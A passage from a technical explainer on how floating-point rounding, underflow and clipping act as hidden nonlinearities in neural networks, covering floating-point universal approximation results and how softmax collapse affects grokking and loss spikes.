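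The results for x + 64 − 64 bear on Foerster's claim that backpropagation would find it difficult or impossible to exploit a nonlinearity missing from its derivative rules. On CIFAR-10, this network lost nearly eleven points when Murphy flattened it, so its weights depended on the rounding steps even though the derivatives used in training left them out. But it beat the network with no activation function by only 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on MNIST, and did slightly worse than that network in chess. These results fit "difficult" better than "impossible", but they don't settle what would have happened in Foerster's case, because steps of 1/16 are a much milder nonlinearity than a dead zone one unit wide.

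### Functions that turn back

Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. A chain of additions and positive multiplications can therefore bend or flatten a line, but the result can never rise and then fall. Murphy got around this by using x more than once. The expression

x − 4096 − x + 4096

is 0 on paper. In float16, take x = −1.5. The first subtraction gives −4097.5, which rounds to −4096. Subtracting x gives −4094.5, which rounds to −4094, and adding 4096 gives 2. For x = 1.5 the answer is 0. Over a longer stretch of negative numbers the output jumps back and forth between 0 and 2.

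By adding up many expressions of this kind, Murphy approximated the sine function and, with 112,204 operations, the square function. He also designed a random-number generator that uses only half-precision additions and multiplications by constants, and it passed a standard battery of 106 statistical tests. Murphy found these constructions by computer search rather than by training networks, and some are extremely slow. They show that rounding can produce much stronger nonlinearity than grad1's slight bend.

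### An integer language model without activation functions

Sarkar and colleagues used clipping instead, in a language model that predicts the next byte of a text. They cite Foerster's experiment as their reason for leaving out activation functions. The model has six layers and about 4.9 million weights, which are 8-bit integers. Its activations are also integers. For each matrix multiplication, the model sums the products in a 32-bit integer, divides the sum by a fixed number, and clips the result to the range from −127 to 127. It clips the results of additions to the same range.

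The paper's main text describes the model as "relying only on the implicit nonlinearity of clipping in int8 operations", but its appendix lists other operations that would be nonlinear in any arithmetic.

One is the gate in the recurrent block, which carries a list of numbers s, the model's memory, from one byte to the next. Leaving out the rounding and clipping, the update is

new s = s + (f + 127)(h − s)/256,

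where h is a proposed replacement for s, and f controls how much of it to use. The model computes both from the current input and the old memory, so the formula multiplies two quantities that both depend on the data. No linear function does that.

Normalization, which divides each list of activations by its average absolute value, isn't linear either, because doubling the input leaves the output the same apart from rounding. Every division and bit shift also rounds its result.

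So without clipping, only parts of the model would collapse into single matrices, whereas Foerster's whole network should collapse into one without underflow. Each layer contains a block that multiplies by two matrices in a row, and only clipping and rounding stop the pair from being equivalent to one smaller matrix. These blocks hold about two-thirds of the weights.

It is unclear how much the clipping affects this model's computation, because the model's description doesn't include a count of how often values reach the limit. Sarkar and colleagues chose the starting weights and the divisor so that a typical activation has a size of about 16. With those settings, the result of a single matrix product is clipped only if it is almost eight standard deviations from zero, which practically never happens. But larger values can build up as each layer adds its output to a running total, and training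 can enlarge the weights.

### Training with a million copies

Sarkar and colleagues reduced the computation needed to run many perturbed copies of a network. They built the perturbation of each weight matrix from two short lists of random numbers, multiplied together to fill the matrix. All the copies can then share the main matrix multiplication, and each needs only a little extra computation. This let them use up to 1,048,576 copies per update on a single GPU.

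The updates use integers too. The copies come in pairs with opposite perturbations, and the program records only which of the two predicted the text better. It adds up these results for each weight. If the total passes a threshold, the weight moves up or down by 1; otherwise it doesn't change. The results reflect the effects of clipping, just as Foerster's scores reflected those of underflow.

With the largest population, the model reached 3.40 bits per byte on test text. This is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte using the model's predictions, so lower is better, and guessing evenly among all 256 values would score 8. With only two copies per update, the model did much worse, although it trained on the same amount of text. A float32 transformer, the standard type of language model, reached 3.58. It had the same number of layers and width, and was trained using backpropagation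 with plain stochastic gradient descent.

The gap of 0.18 bits is weak evidence about the effect of clipping, because the models differ in almost every other way too. One is recurrent and the other uses attention, their number formats and training methods differ, and the integer model's best run took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. Transformers also usually train better with the Adam optimizer than with plain gradient descent, so a transformer of that size could probably do better than the baseline. The transformer also has nonlinear operations of its own, so its score doesn't indicate how a model without them would perform.

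The result shows that evolution strategies can train a language model entirely in integers, with no separate activation functions. The paper's other experiments with this model vary the population and the amount of text per update, and none removes the clipping. Sarkar and colleagues say that leaving out the usual S-shaped functions in the recurrent block was "sufficient", but they give no score for a version that includes them.

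Running the trained weights with 32-bit activations, so that nothing clips, would test whether the trained model depends on clipping. Training a new model with a single matrix in place of each pair would test whether the blocks benefit from the nonlinearity between the two matrices. If the new model scored the same, the gates and the normalization would be providing most of the useful nonlinearity.

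### Who chose the nonlinearity, and which machines reproduce it

| | 2017 digit classifier | grad1 networks | Integer language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the nonlinearity | Underflow | Float16 rounding | Clipping, gates and normalization |
| Who chose it | Foerster | Murphy | Sarkar and colleagues |
| How training detected it | Scores of perturbed copies | A table of slopes | Scores of perturbed copies |
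| Test without it | None published | Accuracy fell sharply | None published |

In all three cases, a person chose to use rounding or clipping and arranged the numbers so that it would affect the output. Training then produced weights that made use of it. Training did not discover an unplanned feature of the arithmetic in any of these networks, although the x + 64 − 64 network on CIFAR-10 comes closer, since its weights adapted to rounding steps that the gradient did not include.

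The networks also differ in how easily they could be run on another machine. Foerster's depends on compiler settings. Murphy's activation functions need float16, rounding to nearest, and software that carries out the operations as written. Any machine that meets those conditions should compute the same grad1, and Murphy found that a software implementation of float16 on an ordinary processor gave the same results as his GPU.

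The language model depends even less on the hardware, because clipping is part of its written definition. Sarkar and colleagues compare the clipped addition to "hard" versions of tanh and the sigmoid, which are ordinary activation functions made of straight lines. A program could reproduce the model exactly in float64, which can store every 32-bit integer, if it rounded and clipped at the same places. By that standard, the model does have an activation function, built into the conversion to 8 bits.

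## What has been proved about networks computed in floating point

Foerster and Murphy showed that particular networks can use floating-point errors. Several mathematicians have since asked what floating-point networks can compute in general. The classical answer for real numbers is the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with enough units and a suitable activation function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired.

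The identity function, σ(x) = x, is not suitable because a network that uses it is a deep linear network, which in real-number arithmetic can compute only functions that can be computed with one matrix and one bias.

### An exact match, even with the identity

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved that this limit does not apply in floating-point arithmetic. Their result covers any function f of d real numbers, continuous or not, and any activation function that meets three conditions. For each such pair, some network outputs exactly the value of f rounded to the nearest floating-point number, for every list of d floating-point inputs between −1 and 1.

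An exact match is possible because there are finitely many inputs. Float32 has 2,130,706,433 numbers from −1 to 1, so a finite table can list every value of a function of one input on that range. A function on the real interval would have to be matched at uncountably many points.

The three conditions on the activation function are mild:

- It returns exactly 0 for some input and a value of moderate size for another, and stays between the two values in between.
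- It has a threshold, a pair of neighbouring inputs with different outputs, such that all lower inputs give outputs on one side and all higher inputs give outputs on the other.
- It doesn't change too steeply on either side of the threshold.

ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions meet these conditions, and so does the identity. Conversely, some functions work as activation functions in real-number arithmetic but not in float32. One example is a function that is constant over the whole float32 range but rises somewhere beyond it. Real-number weights can be large enough to reach the part that rises, but no finite float32 number can.

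The theorem covers float16, bf16, float32 and float64. It assumes that the machine rounds each result to the nearest representable number, keeps subnormals and adds from left to right. The theorem therefore doesn't describe Foerster's digit classifier, which relied on flush-to-zero. The nonlinearity in the theorem comes from rounding.

The words "provably robust" in the title refer to a stronger version of the result. It uses interval semantics, which means running the network on ranges instead of single numbers. Each operation takes the lowest and highest possible values of its inputs and returns those of its result. The final range contains every output the network can produce from the input ranges, but it is often too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, interval analysis of x − x gives the range from −1 to 1, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. Hwang and colleagues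 proved that some network matches the target function and also, for every box of inputs, computes a range whose ends are exactly the target's lowest and highest values on that box. An engineer could then prove with little computation that small changes to an image never change its label.

The same paper concludes that any floating-point program that halts, takes finite numbers and returns finite or infinite ones can be replaced by a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, with no branches or loops. Murphy's random-number generator is a working example of what those operations can compute.

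### A detector made of additions

The proof relies on rounding to turn a small difference between inputs into a step. A format with three significant bits is enough to show this. The whole numbers it can represent are 0 to 8, then 10, 12, 14, 16, then 20, 24, 28, 32, then 40 and so on. As in float32, a tie goes to the neighbour whose last bit is zero.

Let T(x) be the result of adding 16 to x, then adding 12, then subtracting 28. In exact arithmetic T(x) = x. With three significant bits, the whole numbers from 0 to 7 give these results:

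| x | After adding 16 | After adding 12 | T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 20 | 32 | 4 |
| 6, 7 | 24 | 32 | 4 |

The first addition sorts the eight inputs into three groups. The second addition merges the upper two groups, because 24 + 12 = 36 lies halfway between 32 and 40 and rounds to 32. T is therefore a single step between 2 and 3.

Subtracting a shifted copy, T(x − 1), whose step lies between 3 and 4, from T(x) gives 4 when x = 3 and 0 for the other seven inputs. A network of linear layers therefore distinguishes one input from the rest. In exact arithmetic the same network would compute x − (x − 1), which is 1 for every input.

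Multiplying each detector by the right constant and adding the results would give any function of the eight inputs. Hwang and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this method. They build steps at every threshold, combine the steps into detectors for boxes of inputs, and combine those into detectors for arbitrary sets. For each possible output value, one detector responds to all inputs whose target is at least that value, and the network adds up the increments. In the largest sums, absorption stops the total from growing after enough terms, so it never overflows.

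### When a network can tell its inputs apart

The conference paper *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) assumed left-to-right addition and correctly rounded activation functions, which always return the floating-point number nearest to the true value. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) removed these two idealizations. Its theorem allows any reduction order and activation functions that are slightly inaccurate, as those in real software usually are.

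The newer paper centers on a condition called distinguishability. A set of inputs is distinguishable if, for every two different inputs in it, some first-layer unit can be given weights and a bias that make its values after the activation function differ on those two inputs. The unit must also not produce NaN, the format's marker for an undefined result, on any input in the set. Different pairs may need different units.

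This condition is necessary for networks to represent every function on the set. If no usable first-layer unit separates two inputs, the first layer returns the same list of numbers for both. The later layers receive only that list, so the final outputs are the same too, and no network can represent a function that differs between the two inputs.

The correctly rounded cosine fails the test because it is flat at zero. In float32 it returns exactly 1 for every number up to 2⁻¹² in size. Suppose a unit with weight w and bias b has to separate 0 from the smallest positive float32 number, 2⁻¹⁴⁹. It passes b and b + 2⁻¹⁴⁹w to the cosine, and at least one of these must lie outside the flat region. Neighbouring numbers there are at least 2⁻³⁵ apart, so w must be at least about 2¹¹³ for the two values to differ after rounding. But a weight that large turns an input of 2¹⁵ into infinity, and the cosine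 of infinity is NaN. Park and colleagues state the result for inputs from −2²⁶ to 2²⁶. Sine avoids this problem because it is steep at zero.

The paper also lists the Gaussian, e^(−x²/2), as a counterexample, which appears to be a mistake. The Gaussian of infinity is 0, not NaN, so very large weights don't make the output NaN. A single float32 unit with weight 2¹²⁶ and bias 1 gives different values for 0 and 2⁻¹⁴⁹, and a finite value for every other input.

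Distinguishability is also sufficient if the first-layer outputs are not close to overflowing and the activation function can return exactly 0 and values of moderate size. Four layers can then represent any function on the set. For the identity, the inputs can be almost any numbers in the format, up to about 2¹²⁶ in float32. The version for inaccurate activation functions allows errors of up to ten times the gap between neighbouring numbers, in formats with at least eight significant bits. The largest error the paper measured was nine gaps, for the GELU activation function in float32.

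### One set of weights or one for each order

The theorem covers "arbitrary reduction orders" in the sense that, for any given order, a suitable network exists. This is weaker than proving that a single network gives the same answer whatever order the machine adds in.

The proof shows how the weights depend on the order of addition. Park and colleagues start from a network designed for left-to-right addition and pad its sums with zeros until the machine's order has the same effect. For example, if the network was designed to compute ((a + b) + c) + d but the machine adds eight terms in pairs, the list a, b, c, 0, d, 0, 0, 0 gives the right result, because the machine computes ((a + b) + (c + 0)) + ((d + 0) + (0 + 0)). Given the same list, a machine that began by pairing the first term with the fifth would compute a + d, and rounding could then change the total.

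The paper neither claims nor rules out that a single set of weights can work for all orders of addition. For the identity activation, however, a simple rearrangement provides such a set, at least when the target values are finite. One layer computes the products, and each of many later layers adds one more term of each long sum to a running total and copies the remaining terms with a weight of 1. No unit then adds more than two nonzero products before its bias, which the paper's model always adds last. Adding zero changes nothing, and a + b equals b + a even in floating point, so the order has no effect. The detector above already has this form. The rearranged network is much deeper, and the argument doesn't apply directly to activation functions that alter the numbers being copied.

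The theorem still doesn't cover all real hardware. Both papers assume that every addition rounds to nearest, but the matrix units on NVIDIA's GPUs don't round this way.

### The size of the networks

The networks in these proofs are lookup tables. The four-layer construction contains a detector for every possible input. For one float32 input between −1 and 1, it has about two billion detectors. For 784 inputs, as many as the digit classifier has, it has more than 10⁷³⁰⁰.

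No choice of layer sizes with far fewer than two billion float32 weights lets a network represent every function from two billion inputs to float32 values. There are roughly 2^(32 × 2 billion) such functions. A network with fixed layer sizes and N weights has at most 2^(32N) different settings, so it can represent at most that many functions.

Most of those functions are tables without any pattern, and nobody needs a network for them. The theorems give no estimate for functions with more structure, such as recognizing a digit, where Foerster's far smaller network did well. Park, Park and Hwang study how deep and wide a floating-point ReLU network must be to represent all functions in *On Minimum Depth and Width of Floating-Point Neural Networks*. According to the paper's lay summary, rounding sometimes requires a larger network than exact arithmetic would suggest.

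### Whether training could find them

The theorems establish which functions a network can represent with some choice of weights. They don't give a training procedure, and the constructions look hard to reach by backpropagation. In the detector above, a machine-learning library would assign each of the two steps a slope of 1. These slopes cancel, so the computed gradient with respect to x would be zero, even though the output jumps from 0 to 4 and back as x changes.

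Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, show that a network can match almost any target values while its computed gradients match almost any chosen values, including zero everywhere. The result holds for ReLU, sigmoid and several other activation functions. The gradients are computed by automatic differentiation, the method libraries use for backpropagation, but with respect to the inputs, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the weights. The result concerns specially built networks and doesn't show that ordinary ones behave this way, but it rules out any general guarantee that a floating-point network's computed gradient describes the function it computes.

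Foerster's digit classifier is better evidence about learning than any of these theorems because a training procedure found its weights, but it is only one network.

### A change of format

Each theorem proves that a network exists for a number format fixed in advance, and the constants in the constructions depend on the spacing between numbers in that format. The same detector, T(x) − T(x − 1), mostly stops working when it is run with more significant bits.

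| Significant bits | x = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With six bits of precision instead of five, every sum is exact, and the network no longer works as a detector. It returns the constant that real-number algebra predicts, as it also does in bf16, float16, float32 and float64. The theorem guarantees a detector for each of those formats too, but with different weights.

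## How rounding in the loss stops delayed generalization

The networks that Foerster, Murphy, and Sarkar and colleagues trained use underflow, rounding or clipping to compute their outputs. Rounding can also affect a network that doesn't compute with it, by distorting the gradients during training. The best-studied example is an absorption error in the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. This error can stop a network from learning a general rule that it would otherwise learn late in training.

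### Grokking and modular addition

Grokking is generalization that happens long after a network fits its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described it in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables for operations such as division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic on the whole numbers from 0 to 96. One network trained on half of the division table and got nearly all of those entries right in fewer than 1,000 steps. It did hardly better than guessing on the other half for 100,000 steps, but got almost all of that half right after nearly a million.

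Many later experiments use modular addition, in which the network takes two whole numbers below a prime p and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by p. With p = 113, the answer for 100 and 20 is 7. There are 113², or 12,769, possible pairs. Researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest. Memorizing the training pairs doesn't help with the test pairs, so a network that gets the test pairs right must have learned a rule.

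In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the rule that a one-layer transformer learned for p = 113. The network treats each number as an angle and adds the angles using trigonometric identities. If 113 steps make a full circle, 120 steps end at the same point as 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. The network does this at five frequencies and gives the highest score to the answer that fits them all.

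That network trained on 30% of the pairs and generalized after about 10,000 passes through them. It needed weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Without it, the same kind of network memorized the training pairs and never generalized. Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay, but it trained on a larger share of the table.

### Softmax and cross-entropy

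A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

q_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is −log q_t, where log is the natural logarithm and q_t is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer t. It approaches 0 as q_t approaches 1, but in real-number arithmetic it never reaches 0, because the wrong answers always have some probability.

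The gradient of this loss is q_t − 1 for the correct logit and q_j for each wrong logit j. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the correct logit and lowers the wrong ones. The logit gradients sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

The loss depends on a single quantity, the logit margin, which Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, define as

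m = z_t − log(sum of e^(z_j) over the wrong answers j).

The second term, known as the log-sum-exp, is a smooth version of the largest wrong logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by e^(z_t) then gives

q_t = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and loss = log(1 + e^(−m)).

### How the correct class's gradient becomes zero

Softmax implementations first subtract the largest logit from every logit, which prevents overflow without changing the result in exact arithmetic. If the network's answer is right, the correct class's logit becomes 0 and its exponential is exactly 1. The other exponentials add up to e^(−m), so the denominator is 1 + e^(−m).

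When the margin m is large enough, the denominator 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1. The loss is then log 1 = 0, and the gradient for the correct logit is 1 − 1 = 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The gradients for the wrong logits stay nonzero, because each is a small number divided by 1 and the software never adds it to anything larger. In float32, these gradients underflow at a margin of about 88.

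*Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) derives the collapse threshold from the largest number that is lost to rounding when added to 1. In a format with b significant bits, that number is 2^(−b), so collapse occurs when e^(−m) < 2^(−b), that is, when m > b ln 2. The same formula gives the float16 value in this table.

| Format | Significant bits | Collapse threshold | Probability left for the wrong answers |
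|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 | about 1 in 256 |
| float16 | 11 | 7.6 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 | about 1 in 17 million |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 | about 1 in 9 × 10¹⁵ |

A network that computes its loss in bf16 therefore reaches the threshold when it is only 99.6% sure of the right answer.

Some papers give the float32 threshold as about 16. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses 23 ln 2, or 15.9, because it takes the limit for absorption to be 2⁻²³ instead of 2⁻²⁴. At margins between 15.9 and 16.6, the denominator rounds up to 1 + 2⁻²³, so the correct logit still has a nonzero gradient, which can be up to twice its true size.

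They also measure the margin from the largest wrong logit instead of from the log-sum-exp. The difference can be large when there are many possible answers. If a network has 112 wrong answers with equal logits, their exponentials sum to 112 times any one of them, so the correct logit must exceed each wrong logit by about 21.4 to exceed their log-sum-exp by 16.6.

Even then, the threshold can depend on the reduction order. It assumes that the machine adds the small exponentials together before it adds the 1. If the machine starts from the 1, rounding can discard each small term separately. In the same example, collapse would then begin when the correct logit leads by 16.6, which is a margin of only 11.9.

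Barron and colleagues give an example with three logits, 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is correct. After subtracting the largest logit, the exponentials are 1, e⁻¹⁸ and e⁻¹⁸. The last two add up to 3.05 × 10⁻⁸, about half of 2⁻²⁴, so float32 rounds the total to 1.

| | Loss | Gradient for the correct logit | Gradient for each wrong logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
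| Standard float32 code | 0 | 0 | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |

The error in the loss is tiny, but the error in the gradient for the correct logit is 100%. The three gradients also no longer add up to zero, which contributes to the loss spikes some networks show late in training.

### The effect of precision on training

Prieto and colleagues suspected that softmax collapse was why grokking on small training sets seemed to require weight decay. They trained two networks without weight decay, using the whole training set at every step. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers, with two hidden layers of 200 units. The other was a transformer with one layer and four attention heads. Both had ordinary activation functions.

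Most of the experiments used arithmetic modulo 113. Others used sparse parity, in which the network sees a list of bits and has to determine whether the bits at a few fixed but unknown positions include an odd number of 1s. This task had 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples. A third task was MNIST with only 200 training images, which makes the digits easy to memorize.

To test the effect of precision, they trained the MLP on modular addition and changed only the floating-point format used for the softmax. On every pass through the data, they counted the training examples in collapse. With 40% of the pairs used for training, test accuracy stayed at chance in both float32 and float64. With larger training sets, it began to rise, then stopped rising when collapse set in. It stopped earlier in float16 than in float32, and later in float64, which let test accuracy get higher.

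This is a clean retraining test because the network, the data and the mathematical definition of the loss were the same in every format. It shows that the precision of the softmax affects how well the network generalizes. The result for the smallest training set is less direct evidence, because the network failed to generalize even in float64.

This is probably because each extra significant bit raises the threshold by only ln 2, or about 0.69, so the 29 extra bits of float64 raise it from 16.6 in float32 to 36.7. If the logits keep growing, the network will reach the higher threshold too.

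Prieto and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced AdamW with gradient descent that divided the learning rate by the size of the gradient, so the stop in generalization is not specific to Adam. AdamW is a version of Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

The implementation of log-softmax matters as well as the number format. Prieto and colleagues found that a simple rewrite of PyTorch's log-softmax function let networks keep learning after the loss had reached exactly 0. They attribute this to how PyTorch computes gradients when a function has no backward pass of its own. Learning eventually stopped in this case too.

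### Removing the correct class's gradient

Collapse leaves the gradients for the wrong answers in place, so a network could in principle keep learning from them. Prieto and colleagues tested whether losing the gradient for the correct answer was enough to stop learning. Starting at epoch 6,000, they multiplied the correct logit by 0 at every step in a model that was generalizing, which removed that logit's gradient. The model stopped improving on the test data, much as it does in collapse, while an unaltered model went on to generalize.

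However, this intervention changes more than the gradient for the correct answer. In the example with three logits, the loss would be computed from 0, −9 and −9, which raises the gradient for each wrong answer by a factor of about 8,000, from 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. In a real collapse those gradients stay tiny. A closer imitation would keep the value of the correct logit and block only its gradient, which machine-learning libraries allow. The experiment supports the explanation, but the precision comparison is stronger evidence.

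### StableMax

Prieto and colleagues then replaced the softmax with a function that is much less prone to absorption. StableMax has the same form but uses a slower-growing function s instead of the exponential:

StableMax(x_i) = s(x_i) / (s(x₁) + … + s(x_K)), where

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

For the logits 9, −9 and −9, the values of s are 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct answer gets a probability of 10/10.2, or about 98%. The loss is about 0.02, which is hundreds of thousands of times the softmax value. With logits of the form x, −x and −x, softmax collapse begins in float32 when x is about 8.7. StableMax would not lose the small terms in the same way until x was in the thousands.

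When trained without weight decay on 40% of the modular addition pairs, the MLP grokked with StableMax, whereas it had stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax. Prieto and colleagues report the same for the other common grokking tasks and for transformers. Two other changes that limit extreme values also led to grokking: a penalty on large logits, and a softmax that uses the quadratic 1 + x + x²/2 instead of the exponential. Dividing the logits by 100,000 only postponed collapse. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability slightly below 1, prevented collapse but also kept the network from generalizing fully.

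The norm of the weights, a measure of their overall size, rose substantially while these StableMax networks generalized. This counts against explanations of grokking that require the norm to fall. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had attributed grokking to a mismatch between the training and test losses as the norm changes, with training loss staying low at large norms and test loss low only in a middle range. The StableMax result doesn't show that the norm has no effect, and the best range of norms may differ from one loss to another.

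StableMax is weaker evidence about rounding than the precision comparison, because it would change training even with exact arithmetic. As the margin grows, the StableMax gradient shrinks much more slowly than the softmax gradient, which shrinks exponentially. Some of the benefit could come from that difference alone. Barron and colleagues later wrote a version of cross-entropy that computes the original function without the absorption error, which separates the two effects better.

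### Why the logits keep growing

A network that classifies every training example correctly can still reduce its loss by multiplying all its logits by the same number greater than 1, which doesn't change its predictions. For the logits 2, 0 and 0, with the first answer correct, the loss is 0.24. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.036, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.0007. Prieto and colleagues call reducing the loss this way naïve loss minimization.

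Many networks can do it simply by enlarging their weights. If a network has L layers, ReLU activations and no biases, multiplying every weight by c > 0 multiplies the logits by c^L:

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x),

where θ is the list of weights and x is the input. An MLP with two hidden layers has three weight matrices, so increasing every weight by 1% raises the logits by about 3%. The direction of θ itself is then a direction of naïve loss minimization. The rule doesn't hold exactly for networks with biases, but enlarging the last layer still scales the logits.

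Prieto and colleagues measured how closely the actual updates followed this direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. After the networks had fitted the training data, the similarity rose to as much as 0.9 in the output layers. Two random directions in the MLP's output layer, which has 22,600 weights, typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.007. A value of 0.9 means scaling accounts for about 81% of the squared length of the update. MLPs with biases behaved much like those without.

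How soon this phase begins depends on how easily the network can memorize its data. Modular addition experiments usually represent each number as a list of 113 entries, all 0 except for a single 1. When Prieto and colleagues used random lists of 14 bits instead, memorizing the data became harder, and accuracy on the training and test pairs rose together without weight decay. Grokking therefore depends on how the numbers are represented as well as on the task.

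Mean squared error penalizes outputs that overshoot their target values, so a network can't keep lowering this loss by scaling up its logits. This may explain why earlier researchers saw grokking without weight decay when they trained shallow networks with mean squared error. In the same settings, Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize, so removing the incentive for logit growth wasn't always enough to produce generalization.

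Weight decay shrinks the weights along the same direction in which naïve loss minimization grows them. At first, the growth is stronger because scaling up the weights reduces the loss quickly. As the loss falls, further scaling reduces it by less, until weight decay balances the growth and the remaining updates can change what the network computes. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why weight decay leads to grokking and why the generalization comes late.

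They also reproduced an earlier MNIST experiment that induced grokking by making the starting weights 100 times larger. Nearly all the training examples were in collapse from the start, and without weight decay they stayed there and test accuracy stalled. When weight decay was added, the weights shrank, fewer examples were in collapse, and test accuracy improved.

### An optimizer that doesn't enlarge the weights

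If scaling the logits delays generalization, removing it from the updates should shorten the delay. Prieto and colleagues built an optimizer called ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad") that does this. Let g be the gradient and η the learning rate. The optimizer subtracts the part of g that lies along the weights and uses only the perpendicular part:

g⊥ = g − ((θ·g)/(θ·θ)) θ, and new θ = θ − η g⊥.

Suppose a network has two weights, θ = (3, 4), and the gradient of the loss is g = (−1, −2). Ordinary gradient descent would move θ in the direction (1, 2), which mostly makes it longer. Since θ·g = −11 and θ·θ = 25, the part of g perpendicular to θ is g⊥ = (−1, −2) + 0.44 × (3, 4) = (0.32, −0.24). A small step against g⊥ turns θ and hardly changes its length. Prieto and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind still reduces the loss, unless g⊥ is zero.

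With ⊥Grad and no weight decay, the networks generalized almost as soon as they fitted the training data. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On modular addition, an MLP with ⊥Grad generalized sooner than the same network with the best weight decay setting tested.

These methods were mainly used to test the explanation and brought no consistent benefit on standard tasks. ⊥Grad raised an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.0% to 62.7%, but it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly lowered accuracy on the much larger image collection ImageNet and on a language-modelling task. StableMax lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9% on ImageNet and from 60.5% to 51.9% on the language task.

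### Delay and stopping are separate effects

Logit growth delays generalization, and rounding can then stop generalization entirely. Only the rounding effect depends on the number format. The true gradient of cross-entropy shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where m is the logit margin, so learning would slow down even in exact arithmetic. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that plain gradient descent with cross-entropy and no weight decay would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok, so exact arithmetic alone would not help such a network much.

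Adam avoids much of this slowdown because it divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Plain gradient descent also has a second absorption error, in the weights. A float32 weight of 0.05, for example, doesn't change if the step is smaller than about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹. Prieto and colleagues trained an MLP by plain gradient descent and found that the share of updates lost this way increased substantially as the gradients shrank.

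*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) shows that large logits can delay generalization without softmax collapse. Truong trained small MLPs on modular addition with weight decay and rescaled the weights after every step to hold their norm at a chosen value. For p = 59, a 15% larger norm raised the time to reach 90% test accuracy from 3,675 steps to 12,600. Larger weights also produce larger logits, so Truong then kept the larger norm but divided the logits by a constant to restore their original size before computing the loss. This removed 83% of the extra delay for p = 59 and 89% for p = 97. The time to memorize the training pairs hardly changed.

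No examples were in collapse at that norm, and a float64 run took about as long as a float32 run. The delay therefore came from the size of the logits, not from rounding. The experiment covers small networks and two primes, although a transformer showed the same trend for p = 59.

Softmax collapse also has no direct effect on a trained network's answers, because the answer is the one with the highest logit and the loss is needed only for training. A re-execution test in float64 should therefore show almost no change. Prieto and colleagues also found that MLPs trained with StableMax on modular addition had output weights concentrated on a few frequencies, as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed. They call this evidence superficial, but it suggests that the networks learned a similar trigonometric rule, which doesn't rely on rounding.

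Rounding doesn't always prevent generalization, however. When Truong raised the norm by 25% for p = 59, about 31% of the training examples were in collapse in float32, yet the network generalized after about 25,000 steps. In float64, with the same norm, it had not generalized after 60,000. Truong treats the float32 result as an artifact and leaves it out of the fitted relationship between norm and delay. The unbalanced gradients that remain under collapse may have moved the weights in a direction that happened to help, but Truong didn't test this.

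## How the same rounding error causes loss spikes, and when the spikes help

After softmax collapse, the logit gradients no longer add up to zero. In some networks, this tiny imbalance grows until the training loss, which had stayed near zero for thousands of steps, jumps back to about the level of random guessing. Researchers call these jumps Slingshot spikes. They disagree about whether the spikes are harmful, because accuracy on unseen examples sometimes rises with them.

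### A cycle late in training

In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues described the spikes as a property of the optimizer. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 weights on modular division, using Adam without weight decay. The network fitted the training pairs after about 300 steps, but its accuracy on unseen pairs began to improve only after 100,000. After fitting the training pairs, the network went through a repeating cycle. The norm of the last layer's weights grew quickly while the loss stayed low, then the loss spiked and the norm levelled off. The features, which are the last layer's inputs, hardly changed while the norm grew but changed rapidly afterwards.

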